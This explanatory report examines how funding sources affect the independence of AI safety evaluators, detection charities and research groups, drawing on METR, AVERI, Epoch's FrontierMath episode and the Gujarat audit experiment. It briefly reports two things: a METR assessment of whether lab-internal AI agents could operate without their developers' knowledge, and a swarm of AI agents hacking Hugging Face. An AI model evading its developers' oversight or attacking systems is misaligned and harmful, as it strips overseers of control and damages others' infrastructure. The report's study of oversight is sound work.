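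Their interests could differ more over ROOST's research on accuracy. On 10 November 2026 ROOST announced an independent study of CSAM detection tools, which will look for gaps in their performance and produce a practical guide to evaluating them. Buyers have had little information for judging these tools, because legal limits on handling abuse images make them hard to test and, ROOST found, makers had no standard way of documenting them.

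Six days later, along with its classifier, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it did in tests. ROOST calls the card the first for any CSAM classifier. It reports weaker results for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups. A platform could use this to decide which files need a second check.

Rebecca Portnoff, who leads ROOST's study, was Thorn's vice-president for data science as recently as 2025, so she knows the technology unusually well. But Thorn sells one of the leading tools, and Google and OpenAI, which helped found ROOST, supply others. These connections create a milder form of the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays to have its own product tested. The study will be more convincing if ROOST publishes its methods and any ties between the researchers and the toolmakers.

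### Charging members a fee

The IWF's funding model falls between Thorn's and ROOST's. Its analysts find and verify abuse images, and it supplies member companies with hashes and lists of web addresses to block. Members share the cost through yearly fees, and larger companies pay more.

Free-riding is harder here because only companies that join get the lists. The IWF would have good reason to restrict the lists even without a fee, since offenders could use a public list to learn which of their images investigators already know about. The fee therefore takes little away from the public. A charity that runs a deepfake detector for journalists and voters would undermine its purpose much more by shutting out people who don't pay.

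Suppose the lists cost £4 million a year and 200 companies join. A flat fee would be £20,000, which many small firms couldn't afford. If 20 large members paid £150,000 each, the other 180 would owe only about £5,600 each. The charity would then get three-quarters of its income from the large members, which would give them some power over it. But a member that left would lose access to new data, whereas a company that stopped supporting ROOST could keep using the software.

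A small firm may be unable to afford even the lower fee, and a list of hashes is of little use without software to compare them with uploads. *Image Intercept* describes a separate matching tool that the IWF offers small businesses.

The IWF has the same kind of interest in regulation as Thorn. Its evidence shaped new rules from Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, that extend hash matching to more websites, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. The IWF has also campaigned for the EU to pass a strong version of the EU's proposed law, which would give more companies a reason to become IWF members. The criticism of Thorn therefore applies to some extent to any non-profit that charges platforms for child-safety tools and advises lawmakers on what platforms must do.

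### Who is still left out?

| Source of income | What it pays for | What the user still has to pay for | Who may be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn's licences | Running, selling and supporting Safer, while donors fund much of the model development | The licence and moderators | Platforms that can't afford a licence |
| ROOST's contributions | Engineers who build and maintain shared software | Servers, technical staff and moderators | Platforms with nobody to install and run it |
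| The IWF's membership fees | Analysts who find and verify images, and upkeep of the lists | The fee, matching software and moderators | Small firms that can't afford the fee and don't use Image Intercept |

Every row includes moderators because people have to review what a detector flags. Suppose a forum receives a million images a month and its classifier flags one in 1,000. At two minutes each, the 1,000 flagged images take about 33 hours a month to review. At $30 an hour, that review costs about $12,000 a year, even if the software is free. If the forum raised the threshold so that the classifier flagged one image in 10,000, review would take about three hours a month, but more abuse images would probably get through.

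A volunteer forum may not be able to do this work. Reviewing abuse images is distressing and requires training, and a mistake could lead to an innocent person being reported. OpenAI gives its free classifier only to organisations that can review flagged files and report them to NCMEC. Coop provides the software for both tasks, but the forum still has to find the reviewers.

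## Does it matter who pays the organisation that tests an AI model?

An evaluator tests a developer's model so that other people don't have to take the developer's word that it is safe. If the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator may lose the next contract by reporting bad news. Company auditors have the same conflict of interest. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

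Suppose an evaluator charges $500,000 a test and one developer orders four tests a year. If a harsh report would cut the chance of keeping that client from 90% to 60%, the evaluator would lose an average of $600,000 in fees over the next year. Most of its costs are salaries, so running fewer tests would save it little. The evaluator could protect the contract without lying, by spending less time trying to draw out a dangerous ability or by calling a worrying result preliminary.

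Concern for its reputation gives the evaluator a reason to report honestly. Developers pay for outside tests partly to reassure customers and insurers, and a report from a lenient tester won't do that. Suppose the evaluator's other clients pay it $8 million a year and would all leave if they learned it had softened a report. If the chance of that is 5%, the average loss is $400,000, which is less than the evaluator gains by softening the report. At 10%, the average loss rises to $800,000, which is more than it gains. The evaluator's incentive to be honest therefore depends largely on whether anyone checks its work.

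### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, the state required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent their readings to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, and no audit firm could inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

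Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They used a random draw to put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
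- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant passes without looking unusually clean.

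| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the drop was not due to better auditors.

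Plants under the new system then polluted less. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at these plants than at those under the old system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the overall reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

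The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly against plants far over the limit. Honest audits gave those plants a reason to clean up because the regulator was likely to act on the results.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

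The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because every plant under the new system got all four changes. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too small to give clear answers.

The changes also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, a lenient auditor will get more work. Random assignment removes the reward for leniency, but an auditor could still take a bribe or skip the visit unless someone re-checks the readings. Re-checks won't help much if the fee is too low to pay for proper measurements.

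Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, after falling through the first year. The researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else that season could have caused the jump, but it suggests that auditors were still under-reporting after plants had stopped paying them.

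In 2015 Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, and neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the choice. The plants pay for their audits again, but at a fixed price. Gujarat's regulator evidently thought that polluters could fund the system as long as they couldn't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. The effect of this version on false reports is less certain because the experiment didn't test it.

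Credit ratings provide more direct evidence about payment. Companies that borrow by issuing bonds often pay an agency to rate them. Strobl and Xia (2011), as summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Since both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies can't explain the overall gap between the ratings. But the companies that bring an agency the most business may also be the hardest to rate, and the two agencies may differ in more than who pays them.

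An AI evaluator's work is harder to check than a pollution reading. The result depends partly on how skilfully the evaluator prompts the model and which tools it provides, so two honest evaluators could disagree. A second evaluator would also need access to the same version of the model to check the result. Because there are only a few leading developers, an evaluator that loses one as a client may not find another.

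A small market can also help, because news of a dishonest report spreads quickly. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation does more to keep auditors honest in concentrated markets, but they argue that recent American experience shows it isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's books take time to learn. That would suit AI evaluators, who may need months to understand how a developer uses and monitors its models.

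### Refusing developers' money

METR, a non-profit evaluator, avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying mainly on donations. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, or made at those employees' direction. Otherwise, an employee could ask a family foundation to give the money instead. METR's *Why donate?* repeats the ban for prospective donors.

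In an earlier fundraising statement, METR said it was open to donations from individual AI lab employees, as long as senior decision-makers didn't give and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. An evaluator with a budget of $20 million could have taken almost $10 million on those terms from people whose shares might lose value if it published bad news. METR's present rule removes that conflict of interest, but it also excludes many well-paid people who understand the work and may want it to succeed.

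According to the same statement, this is costly because METR needs researchers who could otherwise work at the labs, and the labs' rising pay makes them expensive to hire. The amount METR raises therefore limits how many people it can recruit and how much testing it can do.

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI working on policy, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier developers. In a paper released with the launch, Brundage (2026) and more than 30 co-authors argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. AVERI is a think tank that works on standards and plans some pilot audits, but it doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

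AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The full budget is about $464,000 per employee per year, including overheads. The money already raised would cover about 14 months at that rate.

AVERI accepts no cash from frontier developers but takes API credits, which pay for access to a company's models through its programming interface, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists offers of credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. No single donor provides most of AVERI's funding.

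Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from current employees of frontier companies, provided they are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since an engineer worried about an employer's safety practices has few better uses for a donation. AVERI also has less need of METR's rule, because it doesn't regularly judge the donors' employers. But a conflict of interest remains, because AVERI's standards could make audits cheaper or more demanding for those companies.

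A testing organisation that bans money from AI developers can still have donors with commercial interests. The AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, supports AVERI and writes standards that auditors could check. The insurer could gain customers if audits became common, though its interest may well coincide with the public's, because insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk.

### What disclosure repaired at Epoch AI

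Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, took money from OpenAI and for a time couldn't disclose it. OpenAI had commissioned it to write 300 difficult mathematics problems, which became the core of FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch announced in November 2024. Epoch didn't publish the problems, so that AI companies couldn't train their models on them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025).

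OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the commissioned problems and could see most of the questions and answers. Epoch's contract barred it from naming OpenAI as the funder without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a footnote to the fifth update of its paper. The footnote did not mention OpenAI's access to the problems.

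OpenAI's role in the FrontierMath benchmark came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained in a post on the web forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. Most of the more than 60 contributors had believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied to the post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch later conceded that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company, without naming OpenAI.

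Disclosure gave readers a reason to treat OpenAI's score with more caution, and it lets future contributors decide whether to write problems for an AI company. It came too late for the mathematicians who had already handed over their work. OpenAI's rivals were still at a disadvantage because they had not seen the problems. OpenAI said it had not trained o3 on the problems or used them to guide its development, but outsiders could not confirm this.

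A testing organisation can address a developer's access to its test problems by keeping a separate set hidden. Besiroglu pointed to a set that OpenAI had not seen and that would let Epoch verify scores independently. This set was still being built in January 2025, so Epoch could not yet use it to confirm the score that OpenAI had publicised.

Even when finished, a small set of hidden problems gives only a rough check. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems that its developer has seen and 15% of 50 hidden ones. With samples of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so the 10-point gap is not good evidence of cheating. Epoch would need more hidden problems to detect a modest advantage, and each one takes a mathematician's time.

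Epoch AI has since become more open and kept working with developers. In *Funders*, it promises to disclose industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. *Funders* lists work in 2026 for OpenAI, such as an audit of FrontierMath's data, and for Google DeepMind, such as an evaluation of a mathematics system on FrontierMath. Epoch asks before each project whether it will have full editorial independence. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients.

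The list gives the size of most large donations but no amounts for commercial work, so readers can see who the clients are but not how much Epoch depends on them. Epoch also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. It argues that gains would give it more money when its work matters most. The shares also give it a financial interest in the industry whose progress it measures, although that interest may be small in a diversified portfolio.

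### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on that developer's help. If the developer stopped providing $1 million worth of free tokens (the units of text by which developers charge for using a model), the evaluator could ask donors for $1 million and keep testing models sold to the public. But donors can't buy it access to the developer's unreleased models or internal records.

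METR's early tests show that an unpaid evaluator may still have little independence. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out particular abilities) and did not see the final version. METR later asked people not to describe this work as audits. A paid evaluator with a right to publish would have been in a stronger position.

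METR's terms had improved by early 2026, when it assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without their developers' knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write out as they work. They also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. Some earlier agreements had let companies approve METR's reports before publication. Under the new ones, companies could decide only which of their own non-public information appeared.

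The companies still had a good deal of influence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved the use of its information. This makes a good result less informative. If ten companies joined such an exercise and two left after seeing poor results, the public would read only about the eight that stayed and might think the whole industry was doing well.

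METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. It was slow to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, and METR stands by its findings, but an evaluator that could insist on access would not have had to consider how a company might react. METR deserves credit for disclosing these compromises.

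Shared standards could strengthen an evaluator's bargaining position, because a developer would gain less by looking for another evaluator that accepts weaker terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, of which AVERI is a founding member, has published its first standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, has based its own rules on it. Brundage regards AEF-1 as an early "bronze standard" and wants more detailed rules on matters such as when auditors should see information about a model's training.

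Individual testers can also have a financial interest in the companies they test. Former employees of AI companies often make the best testers because they know how the companies work, but they may still own shares that they can't yet sell. Koivula and Tlaie also worry about evaluators who later take jobs at companies they have tested. Suppose a tester earns $250,000 and thinks a developer might soon offer $600,000. The tester has a personal reason to stay on good terms with that developer, whoever funds the testing organisation. Kahn notes that the labs often hire away the few people with the skills to audit.

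An evaluator can bar people from testing any company they own shares in, as Apollo Research does. It is harder to deal with staff who may want to work for a company they test. Making them wait a year before joining it would reduce the temptation to go easy on the company, but it would also put off recruits, and evaluators already struggle to compete for them.

### Is a charity more independent than a company?

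METR, AVERI, Epoch and FAR.AI are all non-profits, yet they have very different rules about developers' money. FAR.AI is a research charity that tests models and does other work on AI safety. It charges developers market rates so as not to subsidise them but, according to its *We are committed to transparency*, caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of its revenue.

| Non-profit | Money from AI developers | Other safeguards and ties |
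|---|---|---|
| METR | None | No donations from frontier companies' employees, but free access and tokens |
| AVERI | No cash | Donations from non-executive employees, and offers of free credits |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of revenue | Turns down contracts that restrict its right to publish non-confidential insights |
| Epoch AI | Paid projects, with no stated cap | Seeks full editorial independence and discloses sponsors |

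Non-profit status removes one motive for pleasing a developer, because a non-profit can't pay out the profit from a lucrative contract as dividends. But fees also pay salaries. If a charity gets 60% of its income from one developer, its director knows that losing the contract would mean dismissing colleagues and abandoning research. A director who cares about the mission may find that harder to face than a smaller dividend.

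FAR.AI's cap limits this pressure. If it had revenue of $10 million, developers could provide no more than $1 million, and it could survive losing all of them. The cap does less to relieve the pressure on a team whose jobs depend on that $1 million. FAR.AI must also find $9 from other sources for every $1 it earns from developers, so it can't rely on fees alone to meet a large rise in demand for testing.

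The Gujarat auditors were private firms under both systems, but they reported far more honestly once the plants could no longer choose or pay them and someone checked their readings. This shows that companies can produce much more honest reports when their income doesn't depend on pleasing the people they inspect. The experiment didn't include non-profit auditors, so it can't show whether they would have done better under the old rules.

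A company paid through a neutral pool could therefore be more independent than a charity that a developer has hired directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose such a pool for AI. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million. A separate non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the evaluators, who would have to rotate between developers. Even one contribution of $10 million would exceed the $6.5 million a year that AVERI planned to spend.

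The plan covers two of Gujarat's four changes fairly well, since developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. It has less detail on re-checks. The fund could hire a second evaluator to repeat one test in five, chosen at random after the first evaluator had finished. That would add about 20% to the cost if each repeat cost as much as the original. Paying for accuracy would be harder, because two evaluators can disagree for good reasons, and a bonus for agreement might discourage an evaluator from reporting something the other had missed.

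Developers might still influence the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If those companies also chose the fund's board, they could favour lenient evaluators without signing a contract with one. As long as payment and access are voluntary, they could also threaten to stop contributing after a harsh report, and the evaluators would know that.

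## How dependable are donations?

An evaluator that refuses developers' money, as METR does, needs donors who keep paying. Some AI safety groups learned in 2022 how suddenly a large donor can disappear. That February, the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund shut down.

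### What the FTX collapse cost

The FTX Future Fund (2022) reported that by mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 grants and investments, worth $20 million in total, were for work on AI. They included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant on top of a language model, and $1.5 million for a Cornell University group studying alignment, or how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. AI Impacts was to receive up to $250,000 to repeat a survey of AI researchers.

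The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) quotes their open letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Reuters later found university researchers who had never received the money the Fund had promised them. Others were trying to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to a summary by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Prosecutors accused FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing customers' money, so even grants that had already been paid might have to be returned.

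It is hard to say how much each group lost. *Future Fund* puts all grants at about $100 million, less than the Fund itself had announced by June. The difference may be money that was never paid, or the two totals may count different things. The June announcement lists awards rather than payments, so it shows which AI groups were exposed to the collapse but not which of them went unpaid.

Small, new projects were probably hit hardest. The Fund had given more than 100 outside advisers their own budgets and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. About two-thirds of the resulting grants were for less than $50,000. The Fund said it would not otherwise have known about most of these projects, so other donors may not have known about them either. It thought the best projects its own staff had picked would mostly have found money elsewhere.

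### The largest remaining donor

AI safety groups now depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy when FTX failed. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with its chief executive, Alexander Berger. Much of that goes to causes other than AI safety. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which directs money to global health charities, to $1 billion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

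| Recipient | Work | Grant from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Alignment research | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| Redwood Research | AI safety research | $36 million in November 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Data and research on trends in AI | $22.7 million in October 2026 |

The grant to Resolution alone is larger than everything the Future Fund had announced by June 2022. Donations also helped fund Redwood. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

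Individual organizations also depend heavily on Coefficient's grants. Epoch AI lists $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022, about 96% of the money from large donations for which it gives an amount. Coefficient's share of Epoch's total income is lower, because the list leaves out small gifts and the fees Epoch earns.

MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025. Its accounts list eight donors, but about $20.0 million came from Coefficient and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation), according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*. Part of the money arrived through two other charities, so counting the names on the bank transfers would overstate how many backers MATS has.

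TrueMedia's reliance on one foundation was therefore not unusual. Coefficient is a much steadier donor than the Future Fund, which lasted less than nine months. But if Coefficient changed its priorities, some of its grantees would have almost no other donors to turn to.

### What a grant commits a donor to

A donor usually promises money for a set period, after which the recipient has to ask again. Epoch, for example, received general support from Coefficient in June 2022, in April of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in October 2026. The amounts varied a good deal. The April 2024 grant was $4.1 million, 40% less than the one a year earlier. The grants may cover periods of different lengths, but a non-profit still takes a risk, even with a loyal donor, if it hires on the assumption that next year's grant will match this year's.

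A charity can spend general support on anything within its mission, including rent and accountants, but it can spend a restricted grant only on a named purpose. Most of Coefficient's money for Epoch has been general support, but $2.7 million was for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 was for computing. A detection charity with $1 million reserved for new audio recordings couldn't use it to pay the engineer who maintains the website, even if the service would stop without them.

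Some grant money depends on what happens after the donor agrees to give it. Of the $160 million for Resolution, $108 million is the base, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. If Resolution spent $40 million a year, the full grant would last four years, but the base alone would last about two years and eight months. The condition is reasonable, because a donor has little reason to pay for researchers who aren't hired, but a prudent manager would plan around the base.

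Coefficient will be Resolution's only funder at first. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results. Having one donor has made it easier to start. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, while five donors might have taken months and each asked for a different budget.

A sole funder can influence a group without giving an order. The group's staff know who will judge their next application, so they may drop a project they expect the funder to dislike before anyone outside hears of it. The Future Fund created a similar incentive by paying its advisers partly according to whether it later chose to support the projects they had started. This gave advisers a reason to guess the Fund's tastes, although the Fund had hired them to find projects it would otherwise miss.

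This influence can spread to groups the donor never meets. Resolution's base grant includes a small budget for grants to other researchers and for services the field shares. Those recipients will list Resolution as a donor, but their money will depend on Coefficient too.

### Do a few donors shape the field?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher of tech culture, has spent years mapping the groups that call for strict rules on advanced AI or a halt to its development. According to Fortune (2025), Weiss-Blatt found hundreds of these groups and traced more than $1 billion to a handful of donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited this work when criticising the safety movement.

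Weiss-Blatt's map of October 2026 put the total at $2.9 billion, but this combined money donors had already spent with money they were projected to give. Only the money already spent can have had any influence so far. A report by the Bull Moose Project, another critic, counted $5.9 billion in past spending and $37.8 billion in pledges. It put gifts to political candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth of the past spending. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog commentary, called the New York Post's coverage of that report deceptive.

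The critics' argument is stronger when it concerns the budgets of individual groups. If one donor supplies 96% of a group's donations, that donor's view of which risks matter will affect what the group studies. Donors who worry most about catastrophic risks from AI may have little interest in a deepfake detector for local newspapers, however useful.

Some donors also have a stake in the companies that safety groups examine. SaferAI rates AI companies' risk management, and its main funder is Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on such ties, accepts that three downgrades by SaferAI suggest its ratings are not simply friendly, but criticises SaferAI for publishing no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said that he and Tuna had moved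 their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. However, the non-profit may still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Berger answers that someone has to pay for this work before governments are ready to, and that AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He thinks philanthropy best suits causes that have a strong ethical case but neither a majority of voters nor paying customers behind them, which is close to Weisbrod's explanation of why non-profits supply new public goods first. He told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and in July he said he did not expect Coefficient to be overwhelmingly dominant as new donors arrive. His argument is a good defence of spending the money, but it doesn't give anyone outside the small group of donors a say in which neglected problems come first.

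### The promise of $40 billion a year

New donors could reduce this dependence on Coefficient. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. The estimate relies on a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who calculated in May 2026 that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that each year comes to $37 billion. Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so an extra $37 billion would be an increase of about 6%.

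The 10% is a generous assumption. US law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and that rate would halve the total. In 2025, the year of OpenAI's reorganisation, the OpenAI Foundation gave away only about 0.02% of the value of its holdings. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

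AI safety will also get only part of the money. Anthropic's employees may prefer global health or animal welfare, and Berger has "basically no idea" what they will do, because each will make their own choices. Still, 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, 20 times what the Future Fund had announced in AI grants by June 2022.

One of the two listings has now happened. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. The table shows how the value of the founders' promise changed over the first two weeks of trading, assuming the number of shares stayed the same.

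| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' promise |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 20 November, close | $88.30 | $119 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| 2 December, close | $111.78 | $151 billion |

The prices come from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and Lee's *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (2026), a Korean analysis of the listing. The promise gained about $40 billion in value between 24 November and 2 December, as much as Berger expects all the new donors to give in a year, and it could lose that much just as quickly.

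Little of this wealth is available yet. Lock-up agreements prevent many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027. MarketWatch counted up to 315 million shares that insiders other than the founders could sell from the first day of trading. Up to 1.3 billion more become available between 15 December and 2 February, and 1.7 billion follow soon after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. If many holders sell at once, the price may fall just as employees become free to donate.

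OpenAI's listing is further away. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and said the listing would move to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of that year and is meanwhile seeking private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had sought at least $1.4 trillion in September, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. If the OpenAI Foundation still owns about 26% of the company, its stake would be worth $39 billion less at the new target than at the September minimum.

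### From a share price to a safety group's budget

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. An invented foundation shows how a fall in share prices could reach a safety group:

1. The foundation has $20 billion, half of it in AI shares, and gives away 10% of its assets each year, or $2 billion. It has already promised $1.2 billion of this year's money, which leaves $800 million for new grants and renewals.
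2. AI shares fall by 40%. The foundation's assets drop to $16 billion and its yearly budget to $1.6 billion.
3. The foundation keeps its promises, so only $400 million remains for new grants and renewals.
4. A safety group whose $10 million grant has just run out asks for a renewal. If the foundation spreads the cut evenly, the group gets $5 million.

A 40% fall in AI shares can halve a group's grant, even if the foundation funding it holds only half its assets in those shares. Groups in the middle of a long grant lose nothing at first, so the whole cut falls on groups that apply that year.

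The foundation could make the cut smaller by basing its budget on its average assets over three years. If it had $20 billion in each of the two previous years, the average would be about $18.7 billion, and the money for new grants and renewals would fall by 17% instead of 50%. It could also sell some AI shares before their price fell. Employees who give shares directly are more exposed to a fall in price. Anthropic matches their gifts with its own shares, so a lower price reduces the value of both the gift and the match.

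Stan's argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of the past. Moskovitz's fortune began with Facebook, and Coefficient was funding Epoch years before Anthropic's listing. But expected AI wealth already affects budgets. Coefficient said it made a larger commitment to GiveWell partly because it expected "considerably more future funding", and Berger said in July that Coefficient wanted to spend faster. If that wealth doesn't appear, groups that grew in expectation of it may have to shrink.

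A safety group's own investments can make it more exposed to a market crash. Epoch holds AI and semiconductor shares, which could lose value in a crash at the same time as its donors lose wealth. METR's limits on who may donate don't rule out a foundation that holds AI shares.

The effect on safety work also depends on why prices fall. If investors decide that AI is progressing more slowly than they expected, there may be less need for testing. If they sell because a model has caused serious harm, evaluators will have more work but less funding.

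### One large donor or five smaller ones

Suppose a non-profit spends $6 million a year, all of it from donations, and has $3 million in reserve. Its runway, the time it can keep operating on its reserves, is:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − monthly income)

If a non-profit spends $6 million a year, all of it from one donor, and that donor leaves, it loses $500,000 a month, and reserves of $3 million would last six months. If the same money comes from five donors who give $1.2 million a year each, losing one costs it $100,000 a month, and the reserves would last two and a half years. If three donors left, they would last ten months.

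Suppose each of the five donors has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three leave is about 6%. Now suppose all five hold AI shares, which have a 20% chance of crashing in a given year. Each donor has an 80% chance of leaving in a crash year and a 5% chance in other years. Each donor's overall chance of leaving is still 20%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2.

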